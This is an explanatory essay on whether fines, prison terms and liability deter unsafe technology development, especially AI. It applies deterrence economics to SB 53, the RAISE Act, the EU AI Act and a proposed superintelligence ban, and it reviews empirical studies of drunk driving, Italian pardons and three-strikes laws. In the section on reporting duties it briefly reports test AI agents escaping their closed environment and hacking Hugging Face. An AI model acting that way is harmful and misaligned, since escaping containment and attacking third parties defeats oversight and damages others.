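# Whether criminal or liability penalties deter risky technology development: evidence and limits

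## How a penalty is supposed to deter

A legal penalty is a consequence, such as a prison term, a fine or an order to pay for damage, that the law attaches to an act or to the resulting harm. Deterrence means that people or firms refrain from the act because they expect the penalty. Legislators count on deterrence when they threaten firms with prison, fines or lawsuits for unsafely developing a powerful technology, whether it is a drug, a chemical process or an artificial intelligence system. Montesquieu, Beccaria and Bentham wrote about law enforcement in the eighteenth century. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) recount in *Public Enforcement of Law* that economists then neglected the subject until Gary Becker published an article in 1968 that set off most of the modern research.

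### Who starts the case and who pays

Before a court can impose a criminal punishment, a public prosecutor must prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt. The court can then send a person to prison, and can fine a person or a company. Fines are paid to the state. Only individuals can be imprisoned, such as a company's directors, managers or engineers.

A civil fine requires no criminal charge and does not give the firm a criminal conviction. A regulator opens the case, a statute sets the amount or a maximum, and the money again goes to the state. The regulator usually has to prove less than a prosecutor would.

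Liability for damages lets the victim sue the party that caused the harm (lawyers call this a tort suit) without any official having to act. An injurer who loses pays damages that normally equal the victim's loss. But victims sue for their own reasons, so they may not sue even when the threat of a suit would prevent harm. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) gives an example in which spending $1 on care reduces the chance of a $100 harm from 100% to 1%. If suing costs the victim $200, the victim won't sue, and the injurer has no reason to spend the dollar.

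The party the law penalizes does not always end up paying. A company can reimburse a manager for a fine. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the legal split of a fine between firm and employee makes no difference if the two can reallocate it by contract. The exception is when the employee cannot afford the full fine, because fining only the employee then lets the two avoid part of it. Liability insurance shifts damages to an insurer, although Shavell notes that some American jurisdictions forbid insurance against certain fines and against damages that exceed the victim's loss.

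A person sentenced to jail cannot pass the penalty on to someone else. Polinsky and Shavell argue that jailing employees can be useful even when the firm could pay any fine, because the firm can only cut their pay or fire them, and that may not deter them from offenses such as bid rigging. In other cases, they think the state should use fines as fully as possible before turning to prison, because a fine only transfers money, while a prison costs money to run and the inmate's suffering benefits nobody.

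### Deterrence, incapacitation and desert

Deterrence is one of several purposes of punishment. *Sentencing Factors*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington, reproduces the list Congress has given federal judges: a sentence should provide just punishment, deter criminal conduct, protect the public from further crimes by the defendant, and give the defendant any training or treatment he needs.

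Whether a punishment is just depends on what the offender deserves. Someone can therefore believe that a reckless executive deserves prison even if the sentence changes nobody's conduct, and evidence about deterrence won't refute that belief.

Incapacitation protects the public from a particular defendant by making that defendant unable to offend. It is easy to mistake for deterrence in the data because both reduce the number of offences. Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, point out that studies relating the imprisonment rate to the crime rate measure the two effects combined. These studies do not separate the crime prevented by fear of punishment from the crime prevented by keeping crime-prone people in prison. The same ambiguity arises with firms. A fine incapacitates a firm only if it forces the firm to close, but jailing the head of a reckless company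 may prevent his next project without deterring any competitor.

### Gain against expected penalty

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated an offence as a choice like any other. A person commits it if he expects more utility from it than from spending his time and resources in some other way. Offenders, on this view, need not have different motives from other people; they face different costs and benefits. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as

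EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, f the money equivalent of the punishment, p the probability of conviction, and U the function that turns income into utility. With probability p the offender keeps Y less the punishment, and otherwise he keeps all of Y.

A risk-neutral decision-maker, meaning one who cares only about the average outcome, goes ahead with the act if the gain exceeds the expected penalty, p × f, and otherwise does not. Researchers call the probability, p, the certainty of punishment and the size, f, its severity.

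Suppose a firm would gain $10 million by skipping a safety test that the law requires. If the fine is $50 million and the chance of punishment is 10%, the expected penalty is 0.10 × $50 million, or $5 million. Skipping the test is then profitable, even though the fine is five times the gain. If the regulator hires more inspectors and the chance of punishment rises to 25%, the expected penalty rises to $12.5 million, and the firm runs the test. The legislature could reach the same expected penalty without more inspectors by raising the fine to $125 million.

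In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a risk-neutral firm faces the same threat from a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection as from a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance, because the expected fine is $1,000 in both cases. The second option costs the state less, since it spends less on inspectors and prosecutors, and writing a larger fine into a statute costs very little. Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that the state should set the highest possible fine and enforce it very rarely. Becker thought it explained why governments in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries so often combined severe punishments with a low probability of capture.

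A harsher penalty can only partly make up for a lower chance of conviction. No court can collect more than the offender owns. If every breach carries the maximum fine, a firm that has decided to break the law has no reason to choose a small breach over a large one. Becker showed that raising the probability of conviction deters more than an equal percentage increase in punishment if offenders like risk, and less if they dislike it. Polinsky and Shavell add that the first years in prison may hurt most, because of stigma and because people discount the distant future. If four years in prison feel less than twice as bad as two, doubling the sentence deters less than doubling the chance of conviction. Whether likelier conviction and harsher punishment deter equally well in practice is therefore an empirical question, and on imprisonment Durlauf and Nagin read the evidence as favouring certainty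 of punishment over longer sentences.

Courts also weaken the threat when they clear guilty firms or punish innocent ones. Punishing the innocent weakens it because a firm that may be fined anyway saves less by complying. In Polinsky and Shavell's formula, a firm goes ahead with the act if its gain exceeds (1 − a − b) × p × f, where p is now the chance of detection, a is the chance that a court wrongly clears a guilty firm and b is the chance that it wrongly condemns an innocent one. If courts clear 20% of the guilty firms and condemn 10% of the innocent ones that come before them, the effective threat from the $50 million fine with a 25% chance of detection falls from $12.5 million to $8.75 million, and the firm goes back to skipping the test.

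Economists usually recommend setting the expected penalty equal to the harm, which means a fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of punishment. Firms then go ahead only when they gain more than others lose. A legislature that considers an act unacceptable however profitable it is would instead aim for an expected penalty greater than any gain the firm could plausibly make.

### How liability leads to care

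Damages affect the decision differently, because a firm usually chooses how much to spend on avoiding an accident, not whether to have one. For example, suppose a project could do $100 million of harm to outsiders, and the firm can choose among three levels of precaution (the figures are invented, but the reasoning is Shavell's).

| Spending on care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Care plus expected harm |
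|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
| $3 million | 4% | $4 million | $7 million |
| $6 million | 2% | $2 million | $8 million |

Society does best at $3 million of spending, where the total in the last column is lowest. Spending another $3 million would prevent only $2 million of expected harm.

Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm however careful it was. It therefore bears the full cost in the last column and spends $3 million on care. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court sets the standard at $3 million, the firm can spend that sum and owe nothing, or spend nothing and expect to pay $10 million, so it again spends $3 million. The two rules produce the same level of care if the court sets the standard correctly.

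Negligence and strict liability can lead a firm to different decisions about whether to undertake a project at all. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, separated the level of care, such as how carefully someone drives, from the level of activity, such as how many miles he drives. Under negligence, a motorist who takes due care owes nothing for the accidents he still causes, so he may drive on a whim without considering the risk to pedestrians. Under strict liability, he pays for that risk on every mile, so he drives less. If the project in the example above earns $5 million before the cost of care, a firm under negligence spends $3 million on care, keeps $2 million and proceeds. Under strict liability, it faces $7 million in care and expected damages, so it drops the project.

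The difference between the rules grows with the harm that remains after all reasonable precautions, so it is important for any technology that stays dangerous even when used carefully. Polinsky and Shavell extend the criticism to safety regulation, because a firm that escapes liability by meeting the required standard does not pay for the remaining harm either, and so does too much of the activity.

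Negligence is also harder for courts to apply. Under strict liability a court needs to know only the harm, while under negligence it must also determine the right level of care and what the firm actually did. Courts leave precautions they cannot observe out of the standard, so firms neglect them. Where courts assess care unreliably, firms may overspend on precautions to avoid being wrongly found negligent. Even so, negligence is the dominant rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. They generally also require that the activity be uncommon, a restriction that Shavell (2018) rejects in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*.

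Ordinary damages deter too little when injurers often escape liability. Courts can correct this with punitive damages, which they award on top of the victim's loss in order to punish or deter. As with fines, the total should equal the harm divided by the probability that the injurer has to pay. If courts hold liable only one in four injurers who each cause $100 million of harm, each injurer held liable should pay $400 million, of which $300 million is punitive. Shavell would apply this formula to a firm that dumps toxic waste at night, but not to one that causes harm openly. He argues that when firms are unlikely to escape liability, the extra damages lead them to take excessive precautions or give up useful activities.

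Damages also come only after the harm. A statute can instead fine the dangerous act itself, and the fine can be much smaller than the damages. Polinsky and Shavell describe a substandard chemical tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. An expected fine of $1 million for using the tank deters as well as an expected penalty of $10 million for a rupture, and the owner is more likely to have $1 million. Fining the act therefore helps deter judgment-proof firms, which have little to fear from liability beyond what they can pay.

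### The links that must hold

A penalty set in law makes a project safer only if six conditions all hold.

1. The people who take the decision know about the penalty. They respond to the probability and size of punishment as they perceive them, which may be far from the true figures.

2. Someone detects the breach. For damages this includes tracing the harm to its source. Courts have traditionally held a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the loss, and Shavell observes that a firm which expects always to stay below that 50% line has no motive to reduce the risk.

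3. Someone enforces the penalty. If a regulator notices half of all breaches, brings a case over half of those and wins 40% of its cases, the chance of punishment is 10%. Settlements can dilute the threat further, since a defendant settles when that costs it less than it expects from a trial.

4. The penalty reaches whoever decides. A fine that shareholders pay years later may mean little to a manager who will have left by then, unless the firm has found a way to make it matter to him.

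5. The expected penalty outweighs the gain. The gain includes everything the decision-maker hopes for from the breach, such as reaching the market before a rival.

6. The firm responds with safer conduct. It has other options. Take again the firm that gains $10 million from skipping the test and faces a 25% chance of a $50 million fine. If it can spend $1 million on hiding the breach and so cut the chance to 10%, its expected penalty drops to $5 million and it comes out $4 million ahead. A higher fine also raises the reward for hiding, so some of the added severity may go into better concealment. Or the firm can move the project to a country that the statute does not reach, and the risk moves with it.

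## Stating the claim: which penalty, on whom, for what conduct

The claim that penalties deter unsafe AI development is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which penalty, on whom, or for what conduct. Researchers need all three to know what to measure. For example, if a state fines AI companies that fail to report accidents and the fine works, companies will report more accidents. Someone who mistakes more reports for more accidents will conclude that the law backfired. If the law threatened prison for training a forbidden system, researchers would instead count training runs of such systems.

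By late 2026, lawmakers had enacted or proposed penalties ranging from a $1 million civil fine to 20 years in prison, for very different kinds of conduct.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The harshest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence in the United States. Under the bill's definition, as reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system is superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

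*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, had used a broader definition. It covered any system that matches human performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model that matches people at many tasks and surpasses them at few would meet the earlier definition but not the later one.

No agreed test exists for either version. To apply the first half of the definition, someone has to decide which domains count, which humans to compare the system with, and how much computing time it gets. To apply the second half, they have to guess from small trials what a system could do to humanity. People disagree even about artificial general intelligence, a lower bar that requires AI only to equal human reasoning. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, OpenAI's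 president, Greg Brockman, said his company's new model, Astra, could be powerful enough to qualify. Twenty days later, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) still described such AI as theoretical.

The bill also bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits. These include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to hack into computers, to deceive humans, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The sponsors' press release attributes the first two to today's models, so Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that leading developers already have. How much acceleration counts as "great" is also debatable. Reason cites a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates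 AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was being used in research.

The bill's pause on advanced AI is far easier to check. It would halt work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. An inspector can estimate the number of operations from the equipment and how long it runs. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second reach 10^25 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

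People who break these rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly violate the law. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. A prosecutor would therefore have to prove that an executive knew of the risk, but not that the executive meant to build a superintelligence.

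Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution and a permanent end to the business. Tom's Guide reports that they would lose authorization to operate and forfeit the intellectual property and assets associated with a violation. Dissolving a company incapacitates it and frightens its competitors. Its engineers could still take their knowledge to another firm, although forfeiture might stop them from taking the model.

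The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, was still in committee in the autumn of 2026, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027. Casar said in November that he wants a "skinny bill" in the next Congress against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. According to Reason, the present bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it.

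### What the enacted laws punish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to large frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer that fails to publish or send required documents, makes false statements about catastrophic risk, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to follow its own safety framework. Under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a developer that fails to make required reports or makes false statements faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

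Neither law fines a developer for harm. If a model contributed to fifty deaths in California, its developer would owe no fine under SB 53 as long as it had followed its framework, told the truth and reported the incident within 15 days. The victims would have to sue under ordinary liability law. SB 53 comes closest to punishing unsafe conduct when it fines a developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer writes that framework and can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less in it.

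A duty to report may also miss serious incidents, and a fine for not reporting gives a company no reason to report what the law leaves out. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, cites a legal analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not require anyone to report the attack. Under SB 53, for instance, losing control of a model is a reportable incident if it causes death or injury.

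The European Union's AI Act sets its maximum fines as a share of a company's worldwide annual turnover or as a fixed sum, and large companies face whichever is higher. Article 99 has three levels:

- up to 7% or €35 million for prohibited practices, such as social scoring
- up to 3% or €15 million for breaches of most other duties, including those on AI in high-risk fields such as education
- up to 1% or €7.5 million for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information

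The highest rate therefore applies to harmful uses of AI, not to the unsafe development of a powerful model. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, so companies cannot yet be fined for breaking them.

Developers of general-purpose models fall under Article 101 instead. Since August 2026, it has allowed the European Commission to fine them up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for intentional or negligent breaches. Breaches include failing to assess and reduce serious risks, withholding information, and refusing the Commission access to a model. Of the fines now in force, this one comes closest to punishing unsafe development itself.

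### The fines in minutes and days of revenue

In August 2026, Reuters reported, citing a single source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $65 billion by the end of July. No auditor has confirmed the figure. At that rate, a developer takes in about $178 million a day, or $7.4 million an hour.

| Law | Conduct | Maximum fine | Equivalent in revenue |
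|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Missing document or report, false statement, breach of own framework | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act | Missing report, false statement | $1 million, then $3 million | 8 minutes, then 24 minutes |
| AI Act, Article 99 | Prohibited practice | 7% of turnover | 26 days |
| AI Act, Article 99 | Breach of most other duties | 3% of turnover | 11 days |
| AI Act, Article 99 | Incorrect information to authorities | 1% of turnover | 4 days |
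| AI Act, Article 101 | Breach by the developer of a general-purpose model | 3% of turnover | 11 days |

Errors in the revenue figure hardly affect the comparison. If Anthropic's true revenue were half as large, the maximum fine under SB 53 would rise to 16 minutes of revenue. The European fines would still equal the same number of days because they are percentages of turnover. But the law uses turnover from the previous financial year, so for a fast-growing company the fines are smaller relative to current revenue. If revenue has tripled since then, a 3% fine equals less than four days of current revenue.

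How courts count violations matters more for the American fines. SB 53 does not precisely define a single violation, so an attorney general could argue that each missed requirement is a separate violation. Even a hundred maximum fines would total $100 million, or about 13.5 hours of revenue.

Fines can also grow with time. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes a 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, that would impose a fine of at least $1 million for each day a violation continues. At that minimum, a year-long violation would cost a developer $365 million, or about two days' revenue, but a court could impose much more.

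### Paying for harm

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm their defective products cause. It is due to apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product and does not cap damages. Only individuals can claim, for losses such as injury, damage to property or the destruction of personal data, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not claim under it.

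The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult when the victim cannot inspect how an AI model works. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the defect or link is likely. How much the directive deters will depend heavily on how readily courts use these powers.

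Slabe argues that damages are not enough and that lawmakers should create a new crime. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, which Slabe considers rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Existing criminal law also fits the case poorly. American courts can hold a company responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work, but an AI agent is not an employee and has no guilty mind.

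Under the proposed offence, a prosecutor would have to prove that a company developed and deployed an AI system that caused harm above a statutory threshold. Deployment would include internal use, so the offence could cover an incident during testing. The company would escape conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe borrows this structure from a 2023 British law, under which a large organization is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

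The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has instead proposed treating the AI as an employee. Slabe objects that a company's guilt would then not depend on how good its safeguards were, and that courts would have to infer a state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct. Slabe also rejects strict criminal liability, because convicting a company that did everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction expresses and discourage useful work.

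The proposal usefully puts the burden of proof on the party that holds the evidence, and it punishes actual harm, which is easier to prove than superintelligence. But Slabe does not specify the threshold of harm or the size of the punishment, so nobody can yet calculate an expected penalty. Slabe expects few convictions and hopes that the prospect of a trial will change how companies behave, which would require executives to fear a punishment that courts would rarely impose.

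### Where two of these penalties are weakest

The six conditions for deterrence from the previous section give different results for a long prison sentence and a small fine. Executives would certainly know about the 20-year sentence for developing a superintelligence and would have to serve it themselves, and few gains would compensate someone who expected to do so.

Detection is the weakest point, because the developer holds most of the evidence and can avoid the tests that would reveal what its system can do. Employees might alert the authorities, and according to the Los Angeles Times, a researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind publicly support the bill. But a prosecutor would still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a system met a definition for which there is no agreed test. If an executive puts the chance of conviction at one in a thousand, the expected sentence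 is about a week.

The same 20-year prison term would have a different weakness if the charge were training a large model during the pause. Thousands of chips running for a month are hard to hide, and the number of operations can be calculated, so a developer's best way around the law would probably be to train the model in another country. The sponsors anticipate this and want the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but an American prison term cannot produce those agreements by itself.

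The main weakness of SB 53's $1 million fine for failing to report an incident is its size relative to what a developer could gain by not reporting. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $65 billion, and reporting an incident would delay a new product by one day. If the product would raise revenue by 1%, the developer would lose about $1.8 million in revenue from the delay. If most of that is profit, the developer gains by not reporting even if it is certain to pay the maximum fine for one violation. Hiring more investigators cannot change this, so California would have to raise the fine or count more violations.

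The same fine could work well for enforcing routine paperwork. If a required document costs $50,000 to prepare, a $1 million fine makes skipping it unprofitable once the chance of punishment exceeds 5%.

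## Estimating deterrence from a change in criminal law

The calculations so far describe someone who knows the odds of punishment and weighs them against the gain. To learn how people respond in practice, researchers have to compare those who face a penalty with those who face a milder one or none. Most of the careful studies concern ordinary crimes such as theft and drunk driving, because police and courts keep records on many thousands of offenders.

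### Why comparing places misleads

In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers compared American states, measuring the certainty of prison as prison admissions divided by reported crimes, and its severity as the median time served. These studies consistently found less crime where prison was more certain and usually found no relationship between crime and severity, according to Durlauf and Nagin, but neither result is reliable.

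Deterrence is hard to estimate by comparing states, partly because crime affects penalties. Legislators often respond to a crime wave by lengthening sentences, so the states with the harshest laws may be those that already had the most crime. Comparing states could then hide a real deterrent effect, or even make harsh sentences appear to cause crime. States also differ in income, age, policing and other factors that affect crime.

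Incomplete crime records can make prison appear to deter crime even if it has no effect. Suppose two states of equal population each have 1,000 burglaries a year and each send 100 burglars to prison. Police in the first state record every burglary, so the chance of prison appears to be 10%. Police in the second record only half, so that state appears to have 500 burglaries and a 20% chance of prison. Comparing the two would suggest that doubling the chance of prison halves burglary, when the states differ only in the share of burglaries their police record.

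Comparing individuals within one state has a similar flaw. Judges give longer sentences to people with worse criminal histories, and those people are more likely to offend again whatever the sentence.

A natural experiment avoids these problems if the difference in penalty comes from something unrelated to how much crime people would otherwise commit. The researcher still has to work out which effect it measures. For example, the economist Steven Levitt used court orders that forced overcrowded American prisons to shrink, and found that crime rose in the short term. Durlauf and Nagin accept that this is some evidence about the effect of releasing current prisoners, but object that it doesn't show what would happen if a legislature shortened sentences or the police caught fewer offenders.

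### Before and after, with and without a comparison group

Suppose a new law threatens managers with prison if their neglect kills a worker, but covers only some firms. In those firms, deaths fall from 10 to 8 per 100,000 workers (these figures are invented). In a before-and-after comparison, the law's estimated effect is the whole fall of 2. That estimate is correct only if deaths would have stayed at 10 without the law, which is rarely plausible, because machines get safer and dangerous industries shrink.

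An interrupted time series uses many measurements before and after the change, such as monthly deaths over several years. The researcher projects the earlier trend forward and compares the projection with what happened. This accounts for a decline that was already under way. The method assumes that the trend would have continued without the new law, and that nothing else affected deaths around the time the law took effect.

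A well-known example is Britain's Road Safety Act, which from 9 October 1967 made it a crime to drive with a blood alcohol level above 0.08%. *The impacts of incarceration on crime* (Roodman 2017) describes a plot by the researcher Ross of monthly road deaths and serious injuries. They fell noticeably after the law took effect, especially between 10pm and 4am on weekend nights, when drunk driving was probably most common. Safer cars or better roads would have reduced casualties at all hours, so the larger drop during those hours suggests that the law caused it.

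Within a few years, most of the gain had faded. Ross suspected that publicity had led drivers to overestimate their chance of getting caught, and that they gradually learned how small it was. In 1970, the police gave one breath test for every 2 million miles driven. Comparing only the year before the law with the year after would not have shown that the gain faded.

A difference-in-differences design adds a comparison group. Economists have used it to study sentencing laws such as California's Proposition 8, which lengthened prison terms for repeat offenders. In the invented example, the comparison group is the firms the law does not cover, where deaths fall from 6 to 5 over the same period.

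| Deaths per 100,000 workers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered firms | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Uncovered firms | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Estimated effect of the law | | | −1 |

Whatever made the uncovered firms safer presumably helped the covered firms too. It accounts for 1 death of the 2-death drop, so the law's estimated effect is −1, not −2.

This assumes that deaths in both groups would have fallen by the same amount without the law, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. The assumption is harder to justify when the groups start at different levels, because the same drop in deaths is then a different percentage of each group's total. Deaths in the uncovered firms fell by 1, which was a sixth of their starting level. If deaths in the covered firms would also have fallen by a sixth without the law, they would have reached 8.3 anyway, and the law prevented only about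 0.3 deaths per 100,000 workers. We can't tell from these four numbers which assumption is right, so researchers check how deaths in the two groups changed in the years before the law.

The design also assumes that the law does not affect the uncovered firms. Covered firms might hand their most dangerous jobs to uncovered subcontractors. Deaths would then fall at covered firms and rise at uncovered ones, and the researcher would mistake deaths that had only shifted between the groups for deaths the law had prevented.

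### Drivers just above and just below a limit

Some laws change the penalty at a numerical threshold. A regression discontinuity design compares people just below the threshold with people just above it, and assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike. The assumption fails if people can choose which side of the threshold they are on. If training were banned at 10^25 operations, for instance, developers could stop just short of that amount, so those on either side of it would not be comparable.

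Drunk drivers have far less control over their breath test result. *Punishment and Deterrence* (Hansen, 2015) studied tests in Washington State, where a blood alcohol content of 0.08 counts as driving under the influence and anything above 0.15 as an aggravated offence. For a first offence, crossing the higher limit raises the minimum jail time from 24 to 48 hours and extends the loss of the driver's licence from 90 days to a year. The machines measure to three decimal places, and few people can predict their reading that closely.

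Hansen used tests from 1999 to 2007 on drivers above the legal drinking age. The sample around the lower limit had 95,111 readings between 0.03 and 0.13, and the one around the higher limit had 146,626 between 0.10 and 0.20. Hansen counted drivers as reoffending if, within four years, the police stopped them again and they took or refused another breath test. The analysis fits a separate straight line on each side of the limit:

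y = α₀ + α₁D + α₂B + α₃(B × D) + controls

y is 1 if the driver reoffended and 0 otherwise, B is the distance of the reading from the limit, and D is 1 for readings over the limit. The coefficient α₁ measures the jump or drop in reoffending at the limit, which is the effect of the harsher treatment.

Reoffending was about 2 percentage points lower just above the lower limit than just below it, and about 1 point lower just above the higher limit. Hansen reports these as falls of 17% and 9%, although a 2-point drop from the 10.3% rate just below the lower limit is closer to 19%. The evidence supports the main assumption, that drivers just above and just below each limit are otherwise comparable. Readings did not bunch just under either limit, and drivers on the two sides had similar ages, sexes, races and records of earlier tests.

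The fall in reoffending does not seem to come mainly from licence suspensions keeping people off the road, which would be closer to incapacitation than deterrence. At the lower limit, the largest fall came between 91 days and a year after the test, when most of the 90-day suspensions had ended. Treatment for alcohol abuse does not seem to explain the results either. Courts ordered much more assessment and treatment at the lower limit but hardly any more at the higher one, yet reoffending fell at both. Hansen concludes that deterrence was probably the main cause but does not rule out the others.

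The type of deterrence involved is less clear. Drivers who exceeded 0.15 were punished more harshly than drivers just under that limit and reoffended less, although both groups faced the same statutory penalty for the next offence. Becker's model predicts no difference, because the extra punishment is in the past. Criminologists call this effect specific deterrence, meaning that people respond to a punishment they have experienced. Perhaps the drivers learned how unpleasant the penalties were.

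Allowing for specific deterrence, the effect of having already been punished, lowers the estimated effect of threatening future punishment. Economists measure these effects as an elasticity, the percentage change in offending for each 1% change in punishment. At the lower blood-alcohol limit, where the penalty for the next offence does rise, Hansen first calculates an elasticity of −0.22, which shrinks to −0.11 after allowing for specific deterrence. On that estimate, making the penalty for reoffending 10% harsher would reduce repeat drunk driving by about 1%.

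The estimates cover only people whom the police had already stopped, so, as Hansen points out, they leave out anyone whom the law deterred from driving drunk. The threat of harsher punishment can also fail to deter people even when nobody can manipulate the cutoff at which it applies. Hansen mentions research by Lee and McCrary, who found that young Americans' offending responds very little to the large increase in penalties when they turn 18.

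### Prisoners who differed by luck

A collective pardon in Italy exposed otherwise similar offenders to different penalties for reoffending, depending on when they had entered prison. Parliament passed the pardon in July 2006. It suspended up to three years of most prison sentences, and on 1 August the prisons released almost 22,000 people. Anyone who committed another crime within five years and received a sentence of more than two years for it would also have to serve the suspended part of the old sentence.

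For example, one man with a three-year sentence might have entered prison two years before the pardon, and another with the same sentence one year before. The first would have had one year left to serve and the second two. Both would have gone free on the same day, but for the same new crime the second could expect to spend a year longer in prison.

*The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (Drago, Galbiati and Vertova, 2009) made this comparison for 20,950 released prisoners. Their original sentences averaged 39 months, of which the pardon had suspended 14.5. Within seven months, 11.5% were back in prison on a new charge. Among people with the same original sentence, 12.9% of those with less time suspended returned to prison, compared with 10.2% of those with more. Each extra suspended month lowered the chance of return by 0.16 percentage points. The two groups were similar in most respects. Italians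 were somewhat overrepresented among those with more time suspended, but adjusting for nationality hardly changed the result.

From this, Drago and colleagues calculate an elasticity of −0.74, so a 10% longer expected sentence would reduce reoffending by about 7%. That is several times Hansen's estimate for drunk drivers. But each extra month of threatened prison also meant one month less already served, and the pardon gives no way to separate the two effects. The researchers had to assume that time served had no effect on reoffending. They thought this was cautious because the evidence they trusted suggested that longer stays reduce reoffending.

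Roodman disagrees, because most of the better studies suggest that longer stays in prison increase crime after release. If shorter stays explained the whole result in Italy, the elasticity with respect to time served would be +0.48 and the threat would have deterred nobody. Roodman's best guess is still that deterrence explains much of the result. But the threat was unusually vivid, because a sentence that the state has suspended and could reinstate is more personal than a new maximum in a statute. Drago and colleagues also warn that people who have never been in prison may respond differently. Even among the released prisoners, those with original sentences longer than 69 months showed little sign of deterrence.

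Chance differences in court outcomes provide another comparison. California's 1994 three-strikes law doubles the sentence for any new felony if the offender already has one "strike", a conviction for a serious or violent felony. For an offender with two strikes, the law originally set the sentence for any further felony at 25 years to life or triple the usual term, whichever was longer. Roodman notes that this further felony could be fairly minor.

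*Does Three Strikes Deter?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2007) compared offenders who had two strikes with offenders who had been charged with two strikeable offences but convicted of a lesser offence on one of the charges. It tracked both groups after their sentences, so incapacitation could not explain the result. The threat of a third strike reduced felony arrests by 17–20%.

The comparison works only if the outcome of the trial was largely luck. If courts reserved the lesser convictions for less dangerous people, the offenders with two strikes would have been more crime-prone from the start, and the study would understate deterrence. The study could also overstate deterrence, because a conviction for the more serious offence usually means a longer stay in prison, and people commit less crime as they age. Helland and Tabarrok therefore made the same comparison in states without three-strikes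 laws, where such a law could not explain any gap between the groups.

A fall of 17–20% is small for such a large increase in punishment. Suppose a felony would ordinarily bring three years in prison. An offender with one strike would face six years, and an offender with two would face at least 25, more than four times as long. The implied elasticity is about −0.14, close to Hansen's lower figure. Such a weak response would make sense if people give little weight to years in prison decades ahead.

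### How severity can defeat itself

An offender with two strikes faced roughly the same penalty for a minor felony as for a violent one. The law therefore gave such offenders a strong reason to stop offending, but little reason to keep to minor felonies if they continued.

Iyengar (2007), in *I'd rather be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, looked for both effects in California's criminal records. Under the law, the order in which people had committed their crimes affected the sentence they faced next. Iyengar compared people who had committed the same crimes in different orders, and subtracted the difference that existed between them before 1994. This difference-in-differences design compares two groups with very similar histories.

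The law reduced participation in crime by 20% among people facing a second strike and by 28% among those facing a third. But when people facing a third strike did reoffend, the probability that the crime was violent rose by 8 or 9 percentage points (the draft gives both figures).

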